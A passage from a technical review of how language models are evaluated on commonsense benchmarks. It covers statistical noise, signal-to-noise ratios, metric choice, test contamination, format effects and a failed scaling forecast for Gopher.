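Both tests also assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times the simple one. WinoGrande's paired sentences create a milder version of this problem. The true standard error is larger than the formula gives if a model tends to get both sentences of a pair right or both wrong, and smaller if it always picks the same name for both, because it then gets exactly one right.

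### Noise from training and from near-ties

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their documents can produce models with different scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Signal and Noise* by training ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different document orders. They also tracked scores between neighboring checkpoints, and found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a model of this size.

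Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs with different starting weights (R² = 0.82) and document orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore estimate training noise from the checkpoints near the end of a single run, instead of training ten models.

Over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, the standard deviation of the Social IQa score is 1.0% of the score for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the two Llama models vary as much, the training noise in each score is 0.7 to 0.8 points. Adding all of this noise to the error of the paired estimate lowers z from 2.9 to 2.4, which is again below the corrected threshold. This is the worst case, because the paired error already includes answers that flip independently from question to question.

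Training curves cannot replace a statistical test over the questions. Wang points out that a curve evaluates every checkpoint on the same questions, so it doesn't show the noise that comes from which questions were chosen. On one set of a thousand questions, one model's curve can stay above another's throughout training, and on a different set it can stay below.

Batch size and GPU type are a smaller source of noise. OLMES notes that either can change rounding enough to flip an answer when two options have almost the same score. It suggests counting such options as tied, but leaves this for later work. Such flips could account for the 0.1-point gap on CommonsenseQA, which is only one or two questions.

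### Signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks let developers trust experiments on small models. They compare the spread of scores among models with the wobble of a single model:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}} \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{mean score}}$$

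The signal formula uses models trained with similar amounts of computation. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. On HellaSwag, for models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the signal is 0.180, the noise is about 0.005, and the ratio is 40.

The study then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts its decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs of training sets that small models rank in the same order as models with about a billion parameters. Chance is 50%. Each of 25 sets of training text was used to train models of several sizes, giving 300 pairs at each size. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

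The first four columns of numbers below are signal-to-noise ratios at increasing model sizes. The last column is decision accuracy, in percent, when the ranking of models with 150 million parameters is used to predict the ranking of the larger ones.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 | 74.3 |
| PIQA | 14.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 73.3 |
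| WinoGrande | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 49.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 68.7 |
| Social IQa | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 55.0 |

Dividing the gap between the best and worst models by the standard deviation of one model's score over its final checkpoints shows how well a benchmark separates models from noise. HellaSwag has the highest ratio at every model size. It even exceeds the nine-benchmark OLMES average, though only just at 32 billion parameters, so adding noisier benchmarks to an average can make it less useful. On WinoGrande, models at the smallest scale barely beat guessing. Social IQa becomes nearly useless for larger models, with a ratio of only 1.7 at 13 billion parameters.

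The ratios for larger models come from small groups, some with as few as eight models from different developers, so a single outlier can raise the signal. A high ratio shows only that a benchmark measures something stable. HellaSwag's ratio could be high partly because the benchmark measures how well models spot badly written endings.

Heineman and colleagues also tried averaging the last five checkpoints of each model. When they scored models by accuracy, this changed decision accuracy on the five commonsense benchmarks by −1.5 to 2.3 points. Averaging is an easy precaution, but its effect is modest.

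### Accuracy or the probability of the right answer

Accuracy discards information about how much probability a model gives to the right answer. Suppose this probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 over four checkpoints, while the probability of the most likely wrong answer stays at 0.05. Accuracy on this question is zero at the first three checkpoints and one at the fourth, although the model improved at every step.

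In October 2026, Qian and colleagues compared accuracy with this more gradual measure, as part of a larger study of evaluation choices. They used 26 existing models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Models in the same language differed only in their training text, which came from web pages or machine translation. The researchers evaluated 11 checkpoints of each model and graded every evaluation set-up on three properties:

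- Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between the amount of training and the score, averaged over models. It is 1 if scores rise at every checkpoint.
- Non-randomness is the best final score minus the score from guessing, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation over the last five checkpoints, averaged over models.
- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's τ between the rankings of the models at one checkpoint and the next, leaving out early training.

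Two set-ups that each looked reasonable ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models switching places (τ = −0.6).

Qian and colleagues compared metrics while keeping everything else the same. For the small models, the probability of the right answer outperformed the other metrics in 93% of comparisons, and accuracy did so in 6%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy does better with larger models because they get many more questions right, so their gains show up as changed answers. The researchers call this shift suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

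Heineman and colleagues found a similar pattern with the log-probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Replacing accuracy with this measure raised decision accuracy from 74.3% to 95.3% on HellaSwag, from 55.0% to 80.0% on Social IQa and from 49.7% to 75.0% on WinoGrande. Decision accuracy fell slightly on PIQA (73.3% to 72.7%) and CommonsenseQA (68.7% to 65.7%). The signal-to-noise ratio on CommonsenseQA still rose from 5.5 to 41.9, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions.

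These results show that the probability of the right answer is a steadier measure, but not that it is a better measure of common sense. Both studies judge a metric by its consistency, either from checkpoint to checkpoint or from small models to large ones. A model can raise the probability of the right answer by getting better at predicting text of that kind, while raising the probabilities of the wrong answers just as much. Qian and colleagues also set the guessing level for this metric at zero, so a model that gave every option the same probability would still count as better than random. They acknowledge that a set-up can do well on all three properties while measuring a narrow ability.

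The probability a model assigns to the right answer is most useful for tracking small models during training or choosing between training texts. Accuracy is still needed to show that a model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones.

### How many questions a gap of one, two or five points needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. With a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, the number of questions is

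$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. For a paired test, it is roughly the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. For an unpaired test of two models near 80% accuracy, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Wang's rule of thumb halves this to 0.16, and closely related checkpoints may disagree on fewer than 16% of questions.

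| True gap | Unpaired | Paired, 16% disagreement | Paired, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,100 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 | 310 |

Correcting for comparisons on five benchmarks raises every required number of questions by about half. Halving the gap quadruples the questions needed, so most commonsense benchmarks are too small to detect the gaps that developers care about. HellaSwag, with 10,042 validation questions, can detect a one-point gap only between models that rarely disagree. PIQA has 1,838 questions and Social IQa has 1,954, slightly too few to detect a two-point gap even in the most favorable column. WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA, with about 1,200 each, can reliably detect only larger gaps.

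Significant results from tests that are too small tend to exaggerate the true difference or even reverse it, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper on experiments in language processing. Suppose one checkpoint is truly one point better than another, and a developer compares them on 1,000 questions and finds that they disagree on 16%. The observed gap must be at least 2.5 points to count as significant, which happens about 12% of the time. Every significant result then shows a gap at least 2.5 times its true size, and about one in forty favors the wrong checkpoint.

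## Judging whether a higher score means more common sense

When one base model outscores another by more than noise can explain, with the same prompts and format, the gap may still come from something other than common sense. The higher-scoring model's training data may have included the test's text or similar questions. The lower-scoring model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to produce the correct answers.

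### Test text in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for strings that also appear in a benchmark. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3. Their rule was, roughly, to flag any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. They then compared accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the unflagged ones. The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing the flagged questions usually barely changed the score.

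A search for overlap with GPT-3's training data flagged 29% of the questions in PIQA, and the model scored about 3 points lower on the rest than on the full set. A version 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, dropped by about as much. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged questions, which workers had copied from websites, were easier and that memorisation didn't explain the drop. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

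HellaSwag and PIQA are especially exposed to contamination because both draw on public how-to sites. The true ending of a HellaSwag item taken from WikiHow is on the web word for word, while a language model wrote the wrong endings. A model trained on the WikiHow page can therefore assign the true ending a higher probability even if no copy of the benchmark is online. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher's developers guarded against this by removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the tests.

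In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (October 2026), Su, Wu and colleagues tested whether copies of benchmarks in training data affect results. They compared eight models with 4 billion parameters each, which share a design and a training recipe but learned from web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. Copies of a benchmark can only spread after its release, so if they matter, models trained on later years should give its right answers a higher probability. Su and colleagues found no such rise, and no detectable change in the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. ARC, PIQA and MMLU came out at different times but had similar year-by-year patterns.

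They then searched 55 billion tokens of the models' training text for 13-word sequences that also appear in the test items. Only 2% to 3% of the items in the groups they compared had a match. Most matches were with source pages such as WikiHow, and few were with answer keys. Training on text from years with more overlap did not raise the probability the models gave the matched items.

This is good evidence that copied answer keys are not a main driver of scores in one family of fairly small models. The evidence on source pages is weaker. WikiHow was online before and after HellaSwag's release, so a test based on release dates can't detect its effect. The search also covered well under 1% of the full collection, so the true overlap must be higher than 3%. It looked for exact strings, which means it would miss paraphrases. Su and colleagues also point out that the training data of the models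 they later evaluated could still be contaminated.

When the training text of both models is public, a tester can compare the models on the same questions flagged for overlap with that text. Flagged questions may be easier than the rest, but any difference in difficulty affects both models. Overlap probably explains a gap between the models that exists only on flagged questions, but probably not one that is about the same on flagged and unflagged questions.

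### How a 7-billion-parameter model tied with one ten times its size

On CommonsenseQA, the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B scored 85.8% under the *OLMES* rules, while Llama 3 70B scored 83.2%. The 2.6-point difference could be noise (z = 1.8), but even a tie would be surprising, because Llama 3 70B averages 13 points more than the April OLMo model across the ten *OLMES* benchmarks. The original OLMo 7B scored 70.8%, so the April version gained 15 points (z = 9).

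Here are the two OLMo models and Llama 3 8B on seven benchmarks from *OLMES*, in percent:

| Benchmark | Original OLMo 7B, cloze | April 2024 OLMo 7B, cloze | April 2024 OLMo 7B, letters | Llama 3 8B, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 70.4 | 85.8 | 73.9 |
| Social IQa | 56.5 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 77.2 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 80.3 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
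| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 80.1 | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| WinoGrande | 68.5 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| MMLU | 40.5 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 66.6 |

Greater knowledge of everyday objects should have raised the cloze score on CommonsenseQA, but that score didn't rise. General practice in answering by letter doesn't explain the result either, because it would have helped on every benchmark. With letters, the new OLMo leads Llama 3 8B only on CommonsenseQA, by 12 points, and on Social IQa, by 6. It trails by 5 to 14 points on the other five benchmarks.

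The training data is a likely cause. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), which announced the model under its earlier name, lists Flan among the new sources. Flan is a large collection of language-processing datasets that researchers rewrote as instructions with answers. Ai2 added it to improve complex reasoning. The second and final stage of training covered 50 billion tokens, including all of Flan's roughly 16.5 billion. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) reports a gain of 2 to 3 points from that stage.

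The Flan data includes Social IQa as well as CommonsenseQA, whose inclusion is why FLAN-T5's result on it deserved little weight earlier. The new OLMo's pretraining therefore very probably included training questions from the two benchmarks where it stands out. This resembles fine-tuning during pretraining, and it removes the main reason for not fine-tuning models before the test. It is not a leak of the test, since *OLMES* takes its questions from the validation sets.

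This explanation is incomplete, because the first Flan release, from 2021, also included PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the new OLMo scores poorly on all three when it answers with letters. Perhaps Flan has fewer copies of those questions, or their wording is different. Training the same model without Flan would settle the question, but the announcement doesn't report such a run.

The announcement's title reports a 24-point improvement on MMLU, where accuracy in the lettered format rose from 28.3% to 52.0%. *OLMES* found a rise of 1.9 points with cloze scoring, so nearly all of the reported gain came from learning to answer by letter.

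Flan may also explain the mixed results of the two OLMo 1B models. The later one, which Ai2 also trained on revised data, did worse on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which ask explicit questions, and better on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which only require continuing a passage. A small model that has seen millions of questions followed by a list of options may become worse at judging an answer when the list is missing. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is more plausible than a loss of everyday knowledge.

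### Knowledge that the test fails to draw out

A low score can also mislead, because a model may know something and still fail a question about it. Hu and Levy (2023) reach this conclusion in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested what models know about language in two ways, by reading the probabilities a model gives to sentences or words and by asking it a question about them, such as which of two sentences is better English. Models generally did better when tested by probabilities, and the two methods agreed less the further the question moved from plain next-word prediction.

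*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows an idea from child psychology. A child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because the test also requires following instructions or remembering the options. Hu and Frank found the same effect in language models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. More demanding versions of a task gave lower scores, and the loss was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training text.

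A demanding test format exaggerates the gap between small and large models. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 70B leads Pythia 1B by 62 points when the models answer by letter and by 25 with cloze scoring. Cloze scoring is the better measure for Pythia, which can't answer by letter at all. But it may underestimate Llama because it stops a model from comparing the options, so the 25-point gap may be too small.

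A simple model shows what accuracy can tell us. Let k be the share of questions for which a model has the common sense it needs. Let h be the share of those that it still gets wrong because of how the test asks. Let g be the share of the other questions that it gets right anyway, through cues in the options, remembered text or luck. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k(1-h) + (1-k)\,g$$

Raw accuracy can be higher or lower than k, the share of questions whose answers the model knows. Correct guesses on the other questions (at rate g) raise it, and wrong answers to questions the model knows (at rate h) lower it. Accuracy would be a lower bound on k if g were zero and an upper bound if h were zero, but neither rate is zero in practice.

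One case does give a lower bound. If luck is the only other route to a right answer, g equals the chance level c, and correcting for guessing gives

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1-c} = k\left(1 - \frac{h}{1-c}\right) \le k$$

Models score near chance on WinoGrande and Social IQa when the question is withheld, so correcting for guessing is roughly valid there. With that correction, Gopher's 71.1% on WinoGrande means it had the common sense to answer at least 42% of the questions, unless it used cues spread across the whole sentence or had seen the questions before. The correction can't support such a claim on HellaSwag and PIQA.

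A gap between two models has no similar bound. Suppose a benchmark has four options per question. Model A has the common sense needed for 60% of the questions but still answers three in ten of those wrong. Model B has it for only 50% but answers all of those correctly. Both guess at random on the questions they lack the common sense for. A scores 52% and B scores 62.5%, so the model that knows less ranks higher. This can only happen when h or g differs between the models, so the risk is greatest when the models differ a lot in size or in the kind of data they were trained on, and smallest for two checkpoints of one model.

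### Rewriting HellaSwag in seven ways

If a model scores higher on HellaSwag because it knows more about everyday situations, it should still score higher when questions about the same situations take a different form. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewrote each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese in seven ways. In one English original, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the right ending is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head.

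| Rewriting | What it does to the barbell question |
|---|---|
| Restatement | Tells the same story in other words |
| Reversal | Gives the ending and asks what came before |
| Cause | Asks why she lifted the weight |
| Ordering | Shuffles the sentences and asks for their order |
| Changed scenario | Alters the story so that a formerly wrong ending fits |
| Negation | Asks what the lady will not do |
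| No valid ending | Alters the story so that the right answer is "none of the above" |

Alibaba's model Qwen-Max wrote the new versions, and people checked them and discarded more than half. Some of the English results, in percent, are:

| | Originals | Rewritten questions | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.0 | 47.8 | 35.1 |
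| Llama 3 70B | 72.5 | 41.3 | 30.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 73.6 | 41.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.6 | 43.9 | 30.8 |

People found the rewritten questions no harder than the originals, but every model did worse on them. The models' ranking also changed. InternLM2.5 20B beats Qwen2.5 7B by 8 points on the originals but trails it by almost 3 on the rewritten questions. Across the 25 open base models in the study, the rank correlation between scores on the original and rewritten questions is 0.77.

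Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a true understanding of common sense. The size of the drop doesn't support so strong a claim, because part of it comes from the scoring. They scored the open models by the length-adjusted log-probability of each option, as HellaSwag normally requires, but this method doesn't suit some of the rewritten questions. On negation questions the models averaged 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something made them favor wrong answers. The published example suggests that grammar was the cause. The question ends with "The lady will not", and the right option begins with "swings", which doesn't fit the grammar. Two of the wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which do fit, so a model that continues text well should choose one of them.

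Cloze scoring can't handle the "none of the above" questions. Negation and changed scenarios together accounted for more than half of the loss in accuracy for almost all models. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included three solved examples and told the models to reason step by step in English, the open models' average on the English rewritten questions rose from 44% to 62%. Even the original questions seem unusually hard in this test, since Llama 3 70B scored 89.5% on HellaSwag in *OLMES*.

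The column for items answered correctly in both forms is more informative than the drop in accuracy. Llama 3 70B got 42% of the rewritten versions right when it had answered the original correctly, and 39% when it had answered the original wrongly. These figures should be far apart if the original and rewritten questions drew on the same knowledge. Three of the seven rewritings keep the original correct ending as a tempting wrong answer, which pushes the figures together, so the gap is probably larger for the other four. Still, success on a HellaSwag item is a surprisingly weak predictor of how this model will handle the same scene in another form.

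Restatement lowered scores the least, so a HellaSwag score seems to carry over to new wording. Leads shrink in the other forms. Llama 3 70B is 6.3 points ahead of Llama 3 8B on the original questions and 1.1 ahead on the rewritten ones. The results for the four best open models on the rewritten questions call for caution, because all four are Qwen models. Qwen-Max, which wrote the questions, and several of the researchers come from the company that makes them. Without the Qwen models, the rank correlation is 0.83.

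### Do the five benchmarks rank models alike?

If the benchmarks all measure common sense, they should broadly agree on which models have more of it. For each pair of benchmarks, the table gives the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the fifteen models in the main *OLMES* comparison. All the scores use the cloze format, so differences in format can't affect the correlations. The last column covers only the eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

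| Pair of benchmarks | All 15 models | 8 models of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and PIQA | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PIQA and WinoGrande | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag and Social IQa | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Social IQa and WinoGrande | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| PIQA and Social IQa | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande | 0.83 | 0.24 |
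| CommonsenseQA and Social IQa | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA and PIQA | 0.78 | 0.00 |

Among models of similar size, which developers usually choose between, CommonsenseQA and PIQA rankings are unrelated. The two rankings look similar across all fifteen models mainly because the models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and large models do better at nearly everything.

Across the eight models, the correlation between CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag scores is only 0.10. Noise is part of the reason, since the CommonsenseQA scores lie within 5 points of one another and each has a standard error of 1.3. The scoring rule is another part. The correlation rises to about 0.5 if CommonsenseQA is scored with the character mean, as HellaSwag is, instead of mutual information.

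HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande rank models in much the same order, although models can often answer the first two from the options alone and can't do this on WinoGrande. If cues in the options decided the order on HellaSwag and PIQA, WinoGrande should rank the models differently. The cues therefore seem to inflate scores without changing the order much. The three benchmarks could also agree because they all reward skill at predicting ordinary English, which overlaps with common sense, and these data can't separate the two.

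### People as the yardstick

Every score so far is calculated as if each question had one right answer. But people don't always agree on what is common sense, and on Social IQa they disagree with the answer key about 16% of the time. *Empirically Evaluating Commonsense Intelligence in Large Language Models with Large-Scale Human Judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) starts from this disagreement and uses a survey in which about 2,000 people judged some 4,400 everyday statements. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. By this measure, a respondent has more common sense the more often they share the majority's view and correctly predict it.

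When Nguyen and colleagues treated language models as respondents, most models fell below the median person in common sense. When they used a model to simulate a whole population, its pattern of agreement only modestly matched that of real people. Smaller open-weight models were surprisingly competitive with the large commercial ones, although multiple-choice benchmarks rank them very differently.

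This limits what we can conclude from a benchmark lead, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks rank models wrongly. The survey measures knowledge of what people believe, while a benchmark measures how often a model chooses the ending, plan or referent that the benchmark's writers had in mind. A model could be good at one and mediocre at the other. The survey also requires models to give opinions about statements, which adds the kind of demand that Hu and Levy warn about. It is fair to conclude from a robust lead on HellaSwag and WinoGrande that a model is better at picking the sensible continuation of an everyday story, but we would need another kind of evidence to conclude that it shares more of what people take for granted.

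### A forecast that missed by a factor of thousands

To estimate how large a model would have to be to match people, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to their Gopher results, plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, from 44 million to 280 billion, and extended it to the human score. On Social IQa, each tenfold increase in size added only about 2 points and Gopher was 34 points short, so the line reached the human score at an implausibly large size. They concluded that training ever larger models might not be enough, at least in the near future, and suggested teaching common sense explicitly or using images or physical experience instead.

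By 2024, two text-only models a quarter of Gopher's size had come close. The scores below are in percent, and the last two columns come from *OLMES*:

| Benchmark | Human score assumed | Forecast of parameters needed | Gopher, 280B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95 | 1.4 trillion | 79.1 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| PIQA | 95 | 102 trillion | 80.5 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| WinoGrande | 94 | over 2,000 trillion | 71.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
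| Social IQa | 84 | over 10¹⁸ | 50.2 | 78.9 | 82.2 |

Llama 3 70B scored between 3 and 10 points below the human score on all four benchmarks. Qwen2.5 72B was within 2 points of the human score on PIQA and Social IQa and above it on HellaSwag.

Not all of the progress is in the models. Gopher's scores are zero-shot cloze scores, while *OLMES* gives five solved examples and keeps the better of cloze and letters. Gopher's score with ten examples and Llama 3 70B's own cloze score make it possible to split the gain into three parts, in points:

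| Benchmark | Solved examples | Better model | Letters instead of cloze | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| WinoGrande | 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Social IQa | 5.1 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 28.7 |

About three-quarters of the gain on PIQA and nearly half of the gain on Social IQa come from the change of format. These shares are approximate because the prompts and scoring rules also differ in detail. With cloze scoring, which the forecast used, Llama 3 70B is still 12 points below people on PIQA and 18 below on Social IQa. But the forecast's comparison was uneven, because the people who set the human scores could see all the options and the models couldn't. For models that can use letters, the lettered format makes the comparison with people fairer.

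On HellaSwag and WinoGrande the format contributed nothing, and the straight line was wrong. It predicted accuracy from size alone, using six models from one family with one training recipe. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and other DeepMind researchers showed that models like Gopher had been trained on too little text for their size. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion. Meta has not released that text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the "better model" column comes from more and cleaner data and how much from pages that resemble the tests.

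Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training text either, and Qwen's scores show why that matters. Qwen2.5 72B beats Llama 3 70B by 8 points on HellaSwag and by 6.5 on CommonsenseQA (89.7% to 83.2%). It also scores above people on a benchmark where many items contain errors. On WinoGrande, the two models differ by only 0.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.2 points above Qwen at 84.5%. If Qwen had much more common sense than the Llama models, it should also have a clearer lead on WinoGrande, the benchmark that is hardest to answer without common sense.
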